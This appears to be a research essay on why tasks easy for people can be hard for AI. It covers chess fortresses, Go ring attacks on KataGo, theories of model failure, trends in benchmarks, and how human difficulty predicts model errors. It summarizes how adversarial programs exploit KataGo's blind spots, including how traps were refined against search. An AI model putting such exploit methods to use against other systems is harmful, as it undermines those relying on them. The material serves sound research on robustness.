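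Futility Closet's *Black and White 256* (2020) quotes Penrose's explanation that the game ends in a draw under the 50-move rule, which applies when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A person can also see that the number of bishops makes no difference, but it affected the evaluation of Komodo, a leading chess program at the time. Peter Kasinski reported in zenpawn's forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* that Komodo evaluated the position as a draw immediately after two of the bishops were removed.

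The institute hoped that the puzzle would reveal something about human insight and consciousness. Friedel didn't find the logic compelling, and later experiments support his view by showing that a program can learn to solve such puzzles.

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns chess by playing against itself. They collected 53 fortresses and other blocked positions, including Penrose's, and checked whether AlphaZero correctly judged each one as a win, a draw or a loss. They then started half of its training games from difficult positions, without giving it the answers.

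| AlphaZero's training | Test positions | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games only | All 53 | 3.64% |
| Also games from the test positions | All 53 | 96.23% |
| Also games from 36 of the positions | The other 17, chosen at random | 88.24% |
| Also games from 36 of the positions | Penrose's original position and its variations, 17 in all | 11.76% |

Many of the positions are small variations on one another, so in the third row AlphaZero had trained on positions very similar to those in the test. When Zahavy and colleagues kept a whole family of positions out of the training, AlphaZero got only 2 of 17 right, because it had learned about particular fortresses but not the general idea of a fortress.

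The 3.64% figure comes from a version with a short training run. A fully trained version judged 41% of the positions correctly, but the two figures may not be comparable because the paper mentions two scoring standards. A hundred times more search raised the fully trained version's score only to 45%, or about two more positions.

Stockfish, which many players use for analysis, did somewhat better. Stockfish 15 evaluated 42% of the positions correctly with two minutes per position and 57% with twenty. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses, reached 54% and 58%. These are poor results for programs that no person can beat, but most of the positions were chosen or composed to trick computers.

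Some newer networks recognise fortresses much better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, a 2024 paper on the networks behind Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, describes a computer tournament game in which Leela reached a fortress from a losing position and drew against Stockfish. Even after examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated its position as the equivalent of seven pawns ahead, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. The paper's largest network put the probability of a draw at 76.3% and strongly favoured the only drawing move. Stockfish has improved since then, but this game shows that even a top program can miss a win by misjudging a fortress.

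### Why strong programs fail

One cause is that these positions rarely come up when a program plays against itself. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of Go games. Self-play also makes the mistake hard to discover, because an opponent that misjudges rings in the same way won't try to capture them. AlphaZero improved after practising on fortresses, and KataGo improved after practising on rings, which supports this explanation.

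Wu's explanation of the ring attack also depends on how KataGo's network counts liberties. In each layer, a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, it could pass a running total from stone to stone. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties again. If it counts a ring's five liberties twice, the group seems to have ten and looks safe when it is in danger.

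There is good evidence that the ring shape matters. When Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the best move and the stones in danger stayed the same. But convolution can't be the whole explanation, because Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points, also lost to the attack. They suspect self-play.

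Some simple rules may be hard for neural networks to learn even with plenty of practice. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and in the usual version whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can win by writing the heap sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of 1s in each column. *Impartial Games* (2022) found that AlphaZero-style programs have great difficulty learning Nim as the board gets larger. It attributes this mainly to the trouble neural networks have telling whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which changes whenever a single digit does.

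More search doesn't reliably correct a network's mistakes, because the network guides the search. If it rates a ring as safe, the search spends little time on moves that would capture the ring. In ten positions where KataGo had blundered with 1,600 visits, it found the right move in eight when given 500,000. But after training against versions of KataGo that searched more, the attacker set traps in which KataGo's last chance to save the ring came about eight moves before the capture instead of six.

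Fortresses are difficult for search because play can go on for a long time without progress. In Penrose's position, the 50-move rule ends the game only after 100 turns, and even with two choices per turn there would be about 10^30 possible sequences of moves. A person looks for a piece that could break the deadlock and finds none. A poster in *Penrose Puzzle* points out that a program written to detect deadlocks would find the answer instantly in the same way.

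A computer can solve Penrose's puzzle easily with the right method. As long as White moves only the king and keeps it on light squares, Black can move only the three bishops. Three bishops on 32 dark squares and a king on 32 light squares can form at most 4,960 × 32 arrangements, or about 159,000, which a laptop could check very quickly.

### Whether the comparison with people is fair

KataGo's attacker could practice without limit against a frozen copy of it, which no human player's opponent has ever been able to do. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter imagines querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to train a program that beats it. The commenter thinks it would be borderline to say that the person who did this had beaten Carlsen. Such a search might well find strange weaknesses in people too. Champions sometimes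 miss very simple things even in ordinary play. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik overlooked that the program Deep Fritz could checkmate him in one move.

The Go attacks show that people can correct a blind spot more easily than programs can, but not that people have fewer of them. Tseng and colleagues note that it's easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo kept losing to new versions of it after training on many examples. Some weaknesses were found without a targeted computer search. Go players already knew about ladders, and Penrose's position was designed by hand.

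These examples also have the same selection problem as the ARC puzzles, so they can't show how often programs fail where people succeed.

### Average strength and the worst case

A program's rating reflects its average results, so a highly rated program can still have a serious weakness in rare positions. If vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, losing every one of those games would lower KataGo's win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. But an opponent who knows how to create these rings can do so in almost every game.

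Giving each player a single level of ability can't account for the results against KataGo. In the Rasch model, with the opponent's ability in place of an item's difficulty, a 97.3% win rate would put the attacker about 3.6 units above KataGo. KataGo is far above human beginners, yet a beginner can beat the attacker.

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", and Adam Gleave, who led the research on the attacks, prefers "typically superhuman". Beating every champion is excellent evidence that a program will win its next ordinary game, but much weaker evidence that it can judge an unusual position, even one that a beginner can judge. The program may never have needed to judge such a position to win.

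## Why the rankings differ and whether the gap is closing

KataGo loses to ring attacks partly because rings were rare in its training games and partly because of how its network passes information around the board. Researchers explain the odd failures of language models similarly, by what was common in the training text and by the form in which the model receives words and pictures. Two other explanations are that models improve most at skills a program can score automatically, and that people and models are limited by different resources. Each of the four explanations predicts which tasks should still be easy for people and hard for machines, and results from 2026 can test those predictions.

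### Frequency in training data

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text, mostly from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this training affects even tasks with a single correct answer. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common or the answer is a likely piece of text.

One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A person who can decode a shift of 13 with pen and paper can decode a shift of 12 just as well. But a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online, and GPT-4 was much better at decoding it. Even with a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences but only 13% of unlikely ones. When counting letters, it correctly answered "30" when there were 30, but it also answered "30" when there were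 29, a number that appears much less often in text.

Sorting offers a check on whether rare tasks are simply harder. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. They mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order. So reversing an order isn't hard in itself for the model.

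Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with prior expectations, describes the mechanism:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

One coded message read "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose GPT-4's grasp of the cipher favoured "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" was 1,000 times more likely to end that sentence. The model would then prefer "own" by 50 to 1. If it knew the cipher well enough to favour "owl" by 100,000 to 1, "owl" would win by 100 to 1. (These odds are only for illustration.)

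Better knowledge of a task should therefore weaken the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. As expected, o1 scored about the same on the rare versions of tasks as on the common ones. The difference returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with the letter i. o1's accuracy at decoding also still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

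How often something appears in training data seems to matter mainly when a model is unsure. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever time a clock shows, probably because advertisements usually show clocks at that time. Results from 2026 mostly contradict the idea that frequency is the main reason the rankings differ. If it were, machines would do badly on unfamiliar tasks that people find easy, but GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which were new and came without instructions, and a proof of an open problem can't be common in training data.

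Frequency also doesn't explain why models miss the word "data", which is extremely common online. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 39 model configurations on the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters and must include one required letter in every word. With 10,000 players per puzzle, 91% of people found "data", though some may have used hints. The models missed it 94% of the time. Tuck and Verma suspect that the models assign a low probability to its pattern of letters.

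### How words and images reach the model

Models receive text as tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words. A model counting the r's in "strawberry" therefore doesn't receive the letters one by one, which could explain mistakes with spelling. If that were the explanation, tasks involving letters should stay hard for machines.

The evidence that tokenization explains why models miscount is weak. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, and a model could in principle learn the count for every token in its vocabulary. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy at counting letters depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted the items in a list more accurately when they were random strings than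 when they were items that used about a quarter as many tokens.

The Spelling Bee results support the same conclusion. None of the 39 configurations gave a final answer containing a forbidden letter, so the models could tell which letters a word contained. Small open models still count letters badly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), they scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, but the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was. That looks more like a default answer, similar to "10:10", than a misreading of the letters.

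The case is much stronger for images. A typical model converts a picture once into a fixed series of tokens, whereas a person keeps looking back at it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 17 kinds of task that are hard to do from a description, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the separate fields in an aerial photograph. If image input is the problem, these tasks should be easy for people and hard for machines. In July 2026, three people averaged 96.1%, at about 34 seconds per item, while the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

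Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the highest setting increased its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost. When models had to list what they passed along a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. On clock reading, the version of Qwen 3-VL that reasons before answering scored 14.4% on an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, compared with 39.4% for the version that answers directly.

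The best test of the cause is to change how a model receives an image. *ResVision* (2026) did this with a better way of resizing images and re-inspecting parts of them. It used *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of 388 picture puzzles based on textbooks and tests for young children. Averaged over four models, accuracy rose from 42% to 78% at spotting small differences, but only from 40% to 51% at following lines and paths. Poor image input therefore explains much of the trouble with fine detail, but less of the trouble with tracing.

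Lost detail can't explain everything about vision, though. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared GPT-6 Astra with human scores that benchmarks had reported:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
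| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognising what an image shows | 77.0 | 98.9 |

Astra matched people at reading text, which depends on fine detail, but was far behind them at recognition, which often depends less on fine detail. Models have also become good at detecting AI-generated portraits, which seems to require noticing very subtle details. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that no model beat adults in their 20s and 30s at this task in June 2026, but two newly released models did in July.

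A model that misreads an image may still have received the detail it needed. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way the symbols on eye charts faced. Grok's accuracy rose from 64.1% in its fast mode to 96.6% in its thinking mode. If both modes process images in the same way, the fast mode had the same visual information but made less use of it.

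### Skills that a program can score

When a program can check answers, a company can have a model attempt millions of problems, more than any teacher could mark, and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Narayanan made a similar point about tasks whose results are easy to verify. The tasks that stay easy for people and hard for machines should therefore be those that are slow or expensive to score.

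OpenAI's o1 provides some of the best evidence that training can narrow the gap. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and it did far better than earlier models on rare tasks such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. However, o1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the extra writing.

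The prediction has held up well in 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. By contrast, models did badly at designing evaluations for METR, and nobody has a program that could have scored those designs. According to Stanford HAI, AI agents' accuracy on OSWorld's computer tasks rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of people's, while robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. A computer can run thousands of office tasks at once, but a robot learning to wash pans in a real kitchen has to wait for more dirty pans before it can practise again. Robots also have clumsy hands, so feedback is only part of the reason they lag behind.

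Tangled ropes and clock faces are a serious problem for this explanation. Zhang and colleagues' software can generate any number of tangles, each with a known answer, and a programmer could generate a million clock faces in an afternoon. Few skills are easier to score, yet models were very bad at both. A defender of the explanation could reply that companies hadn't trained their models on these tasks. That would fit the rapid rise in ClockBench scores once the test became known, but it also makes the explanation harder to refute, because companies rarely publish what they train their models on.

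### Different limits

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and they get tired, while a model can take in a whole book and write out thousands of steps. But a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, and answering questions doesn't change what it has learned. A person, by contrast, is much better at a job after a year than on the first day.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best experiment on how memory affects performance, because the model stayed the same and mainly its memory changed. Astra scored much higher when the harness preserved its reasoning than when the model could carry forward only its saved notes. ARC Prize also observed Astra inventing a shorthand to keep track of each game, much as a person might take notes.

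On this account, the tasks that are now easy for people and hard for machines should depend on long experience in one place. Two findings fit this. METR found that AI agents perform more like outside contractors than like the people who maintain its code, and Epoch AI found that recent models fell short of its standard for employees. But Epoch also found weaknesses, such as relying on first attempts, that have little to do with memory.

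Following a tangled rope is also a problem for this explanation, because everything needed is in one picture and the task takes a person half a minute. The Spelling Bee doesn't fit well either. Long words should strain human working memory, but people were only 1.3 times less successful with words of seven or more letters than with four-letter words. Models were between 1.5 and more than 71 times less successful.

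### Easy items that models still fail

Some of these causes may be easier to remove than others. A new harness gave Astra a better memory without retraining, but nobody has yet found a comparable fix for tracing lines. So the gap between people and machines could close faster on some tasks than on others.

People who say the gap is closing can mean that models fail fewer of the items people find easy, that the two difficulty rankings agree more closely, or that models master new puzzles sooner.

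On fixed tests, models fail fewer easy items than they used to. The best ClockBench score rose fivefold in the year to September 2026. On BabyVision, where adults score 94.1%, the best model scored 49.7% in January 2026. By November, the four models using ResVision averaged about 72%.

But researchers can still find plenty of new items of this kind. In November 2026, Su, Lin and colleagues collected 2,876 questions about pictures for *HumanSightBench*. Three people had independently answered each question correctly, and the researchers had removed any that were too easy for models. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% within three tries and got almost 1,000 wrong every time.

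Astra solved only 27.5% of the counting questions in HumanSightBench, but it scored 82.7% on counting in Rasheed and colleagues' tests. The pictures were different, but much of the gap is probably because HumanSightBench left out questions that were easy for models. It therefore shows that there are still many questions models get wrong, but not whether such questions are becoming rarer. Measuring that would require a set of everyday pictures and questions that nobody had filtered by how models did.

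### Agreement between the rankings

A model can fail fewer easy items while its difficulty ranking agrees less with people's. Suppose a test has 50 items that are hard for people and 50 that are easy, and treat the model's result on each item as simply right or wrong:

| Model | Hard items failed | Easy items failed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Newer | 4 | 1 | 0.14 |
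| Perfect | 0 | 0 | None |

The older and newer models both fail four times as many hard items as easy ones. But the newer model gets almost everything right, so most hard items now have the same score as the easy ones, and the correlation falls. A perfect model would have no correlation at all, because every item would tie. Some exams are already too easy to rank questions by a model's mistakes. On the German medical exam, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro made too few.

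Whether agreement is rising can only be fairly tested on tasks that models still often fail. The Spelling Bee is one such task, as the best model found only 68% of the words. Making a model larger didn't bring its ranking closer to people's. Across Qwen's four standard models, which range from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the rank correlation with human difficulty stayed between 0.28 and 0.30. The correlation was somewhat higher for stronger model families, at 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, which both found far more words.

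Ties explain a little of that difference. If a model misses a share p of the items, and each item counts only as found or missed, the highest possible rank correlation is about √(3p(1 − p)). This maximum is 0.73 for the largest Qwen model, which found 23% of the words, and 0.81 for GPT-5-mini. The difference between these maximums is too small to explain a rise from about 0.3 to 0.41.

Still, this evidence comes from one word game and three families of models from 2025. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* found that larger models weren't reliably better at guessing what students find hard, though guessing this is different from finding the same things hard. The leading models of late 2026 fail too few questions on most exams for us to tell whether the gap is closing.

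The number of tokens these models use might measure difficulty better than their errors do. When o1 made acronyms, it got 100% right on the common version of the task and 99.9% on the rare one, but McCoy and colleagues found that it used far more tokens on the rare version. Researchers could rank exam questions by the tokens a model needs and compare that ranking with how long students take, which would let them measure agreement even after the model had stopped making mistakes.

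### How long new puzzles last

The three versions of ARC-AGI lasted about five years, one year and less than six months, but this trend comes from one series by one group of designers, and the last figure depends on which harness counts. ClockBench has lasted longer than ARC-AGI-3, although reading a clock seems much simpler than working out the rules of an unknown game.

How long a puzzle set stays hard for machines also depends on how much attention companies give it. ARC-AGI is famous and offers prize money, so machines may solve its puzzles sooner than equally hard ones that nobody is working on.

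There is strong evidence that models fail fewer of the easy items on existing tests than they used to. There is also some evidence that they are solving new puzzles sooner, at least when those puzzles attract a lot of effort. There is little evidence that the two difficulty rankings are becoming more alike. Models may be catching up on tasks that people find easy simply because they are getting better at almost everything, which can happen even if they don't find the same things hard as people do.

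## Predicting a model's failures from human difficulty

People already use their own sense of difficulty to decide when to trust a model. If a new colleague can solve differential equations, we usually don't check their addition. The same reasoning works for an AI model only if mostly the same tasks are hard for the model and for people, and if the model makes almost no mistakes below some level of difficulty.

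A model can meet one of these conditions without the other. Suppose a tester sorts questions into ten equal groups by how hard people find them, and two models each get 80% right overall. Model A gets every question right in the eight easiest groups and every question wrong in the two hardest. Model B gets 98% right in the easiest group, and its score drops by four percentage points with each harder group, to 62% in the hardest. Model B's success rate follows human difficulty perfectly, but it makes mistakes in every group, so only Model A's answers to easy questions are safe to use unchecked.

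### Five kinds of question and 32 models

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that real models were more like Model B. They tested ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve of BigScience's BLOOM models. Some were "raw" models, trained only to predict text, and others were also trained to follow instructions. All of them date from 2023 or earlier.

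| Domain | Task | Measure of difficulty | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | How many times a digit carries over | 3,142 |
| Anagrams | Turn 3 to 20 jumbled letters into a word | Number of letters | 1,570 |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is | 2,341 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings | 1,544 |
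| Transformations | Edit or reformat information, such as a schedule | Length of the text and amount of change | 730 |

To put the five domains on one scale, Zhou and colleagues surveyed people online about how hard the questions were. For each domain except science, where ratings already existed, they picked the feature of the questions that best matched people's expectations. They then fitted a curve to convert each measure into the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scored 97. The scale measures how hard people think a question is, not how many actually fail it, which suits the purpose because users decide what to trust based on what they expect.

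Each model answered 15 wordings of every question, which produced about 4.2 million answers. Success fell as human difficulty rose, and the correlation between the two was strong for every model family and domain except BLOOM on addition. The correlations were much stronger than those on exams, probably because the questions varied far more in difficulty and because Zhou and colleagues averaged the results over groups of questions.

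But almost no level of difficulty was free of errors. Every LLaMA model got less than 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The only near exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions of low to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers had been adding harder material to the training data and aiming for higher benchmark scores, which a model can achieve without getting all the easy questions right.

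The wording of a question mattered too. A model could fail on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed on "3913 + 92 =". Models with further training were less sensitive to wording, but some wordings that worked well on hard questions produced more mistakes on easy ones.

### Wrong answers and people who accept them

Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from *avoidant* ones, in which a model declines to answer or produces something that isn't an answer. The raw models avoided many questions, while the models with further training avoided far fewer and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead. Avoidance didn't generally increase with difficulty, so a confident answer to a very hard question didn't mean the model could handle it.

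Whether this made the models less reliable depends on the measure used. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an older model gets 30 right and 20 wrong and avoids 50, while a newer one gets 60 right and 35 wrong and avoids 5. When the newer model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 88% of the time, compared with 29% for the older model. But only 37% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 40% for the older model. Much of what counted as avoidance in the older models was also text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than real caution.

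Users could still be safe if they noticed the wrong answers. In a second survey, participants saw models' answers and judged whether each was correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, both of which are simple to check. On other kinds of question they often marked wrong answers as right, even when they could recognise the question as hard. Most participants weren't experts, and a chemist would presumably do better on the chemistry questions, but people often ask a model because they don't know the answer.

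### Simple mistakes in newer models

The *Nature* paper did not cover models that use tools or reason at length. In an online supplement, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024. The examples show that a model can make simple mistakes, but they don't measure how often it does.

Measuring how often models fail requires a correct answer key. By early 2025, models scored around 95% on many older benchmarks, and researchers often blamed the remaining errors on the benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 15 of these benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed faulty questions, such as a problem about cows in which there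 were ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in another.

The researchers who blamed the benchmarks were partly right. Faulty questions and answer keys accounted for 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The rest of the GSM8K errors were real. On the 274 GSM8K questions that remained, the 24 models averaged 5.2 mistakes each, an error rate of 1.9%.

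Difficulty predicted these mistakes better for some models than for others. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 3 mistakes on the primary-school problems and 21 on 268 high-school ones, as a user would expect. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made 2 mistakes on the primary-school problems and 1 on the high-school ones, so few that it's hard to tell whether the high-school problems were any harder for it.

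On 150 problems that needed only one arithmetic operation, 19 of the 24 models made no mistakes. This looks like the safe area that was missing from the *Nature* results, but 150 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to 2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

Some of the mistakes had causes that users would be unlikely to think of. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number. In one problem, 4,422 students needed buses with six seats each. The model correctly calculated that they needed 737 buses, then answered 738. It made this mistake more often when the answer had few divisors, which doesn't make a division harder for people, and 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number.

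Making a problem easier can make a model more likely to fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, altered well-known maths and logic puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Models that were very good at the original puzzles tended to fail the trivial versions, often in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. Someone who has seen a model solve a famous puzzle therefore can't safely assume that it will solve an easier version.

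The models in both of these studies are more than a year old. The best models of 2026 make fewer mistakes of this kind, though they still missed a few of Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions. Models also differ in which questions they miss. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday trick questions like the one in its title, where the answer is no because the car has to be there. The weaker open models tended to fail the same questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual pattern of failures, appearing in all five of the least similar pairs of models. If this is typical of strong models, one model's failures will be little help in predicting another's.

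### Where the errors fall

Even a low error rate on easy questions can matter a great deal, because people ask so many of them. Suppose a company puts 1,000 questions to a model, and people would find 800 of them easy and 200 hard:

| | Questions | Error rate | Errors | Answers to check per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 800 | 2% | 16 | 50 |
| Hard for people | 200 | 10% | 20 | 10 |

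The model is five times as likely to fail a hard question as an easy one, but 16 of its 36 errors (44%) are on easy questions, where users are least likely to check its answers. If staff check only the answers to hard questions and correct every mistake, those 16 errors remain and the overall error rate falls from 3.6% to 1.6%.

Human difficulty is still useful here, because when staff check answers to hard questions, they find an error in one of every 10, compared with one of every 50 for easy questions. But the answers to easy questions also need some checking.

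If the next model improves only on hard questions, as GPT-4 mostly did, a larger share of its errors will be on easy questions. If its error rate on hard questions falls to 4%, it makes 8 errors there and still makes 16 on the easy ones, so two-thirds of its errors are on easy questions. The new model makes fewer errors overall, but checking only the hard answers catches a smaller share of them.

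### What people expect from a model

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were fairly predictable. A mistake was more likely than a correct answer to change their estimate, and a mistake on a basic question could lower their expectations for a hard one.

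Vafa and colleagues also describe how a better model can give worse results. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all three. If there are 100 questions of each type, the user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers, but gives the second model all 300 and gets 100 wrong answers. Those errors come entirely from the user's reasonable guess that the second model could also do single-variable calculus.

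Researchers compared predictions of what people would expect with the results of eight models. For users who would rely on an answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best. For users who needed to be 99% sure, it matched them worst, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. That difference is tiny and was calculated from 500 random pairs of questions, so it could be due to chance. The participants also didn't know which model they were judging, whereas real users can learn how a particular model behaves.

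*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people assume that tasks they find hard are also hard for AI. It used 414 questions from an international school maths and science test. People got 67% right on average and ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, got 82%, but its mistakes had no relation to how hard people found the questions. Yet when a question's failure rate among people was 10 percentage points higher, participants put ChatGPT's chance of success about 3.2 points lower, compared with about 6.5 points lower for another person. Participants therefore expected too strong a relation for ChatGPT on these questions, although expecting a weaker relation for AI than for people would be sensible on exams where the two difficulty rankings are weakly related.

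These expectations led people to use the AI for the wrong tasks. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between giving a maths question to a person or to an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard questions, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to use people for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones, which would succeed 72% of the time if there were equally many of each. Yet 34% of participants ended up using the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like style, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The groups had just under 60 people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

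People can also trust an AI too little because its mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real answers from a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. The answers were all equally useless, but some reflected a misunderstanding a person might have, and others one that no person would. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one would be a human sort of mistake, while advice on baby food would not. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones.

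Other experiments found the same tendency. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI meant to spot people near railway tracks. They took off about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and about 12 more when the person was easy to see. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

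### When experts misjudge the task

People who know the work well make this mistake too. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half developed ideas for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 was good at, and those who used it produced clearly better work. The other half advised a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The two assignments were meant to be about equally complex. But according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the numbers in the brand assignment correctly and missed an important clue in the interviews.

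| Brand assignment | Correct answer | Average time | Coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants who used GPT-4 were wrong more often, but they worked faster and wrote more coherent answers, so a manager who judged the answers by how well they read would have preferred theirs. The introduction to prompting didn't appear to help, though with about 120 people per group, the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

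The researchers had tested the brand assignment to make sure that GPT-4 would do badly on it without human guidance, so the experiment can't show how often consultants meet such tasks. A current model might well find the clue. But the consultants were doing familiar work, with part of their bonus at stake, and many still couldn't tell that they should distrust the AI on this task.

### Better ways to predict a failure

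The simplest alternative is to ask the model how hard a question is. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tried this with 38 models and 60 graduate-level economics problems, asking each model to rate every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between the ratings and the models' accuracy was only −0.185. Akimitsu also tested each problem with an irrelevant passage added:

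| Model's own rating | Accuracy on the original problem | Accuracy with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models could pick out the very hardest problems, but they were no more likely to solve a problem they rated 2 than one they rated 6. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy most on problems the models rated easy. This is partly because the models never solved 42% of the problems they rated hardest, so accuracy had less room to fall there. The pattern weakened when Akimitsu left out the problems a model never solved.

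Asking the same question several times doesn't always help predict failures either. Akimitsu's models answered each version five times. Adding the irrelevant passage lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points, but their answers varied about as much between runs as they did without it. A user who took agreement between runs as a sign of correctness would have missed most of these errors. However, the models ran at a setting that keeps random variation low, and repeated runs might be more informative at other settings.

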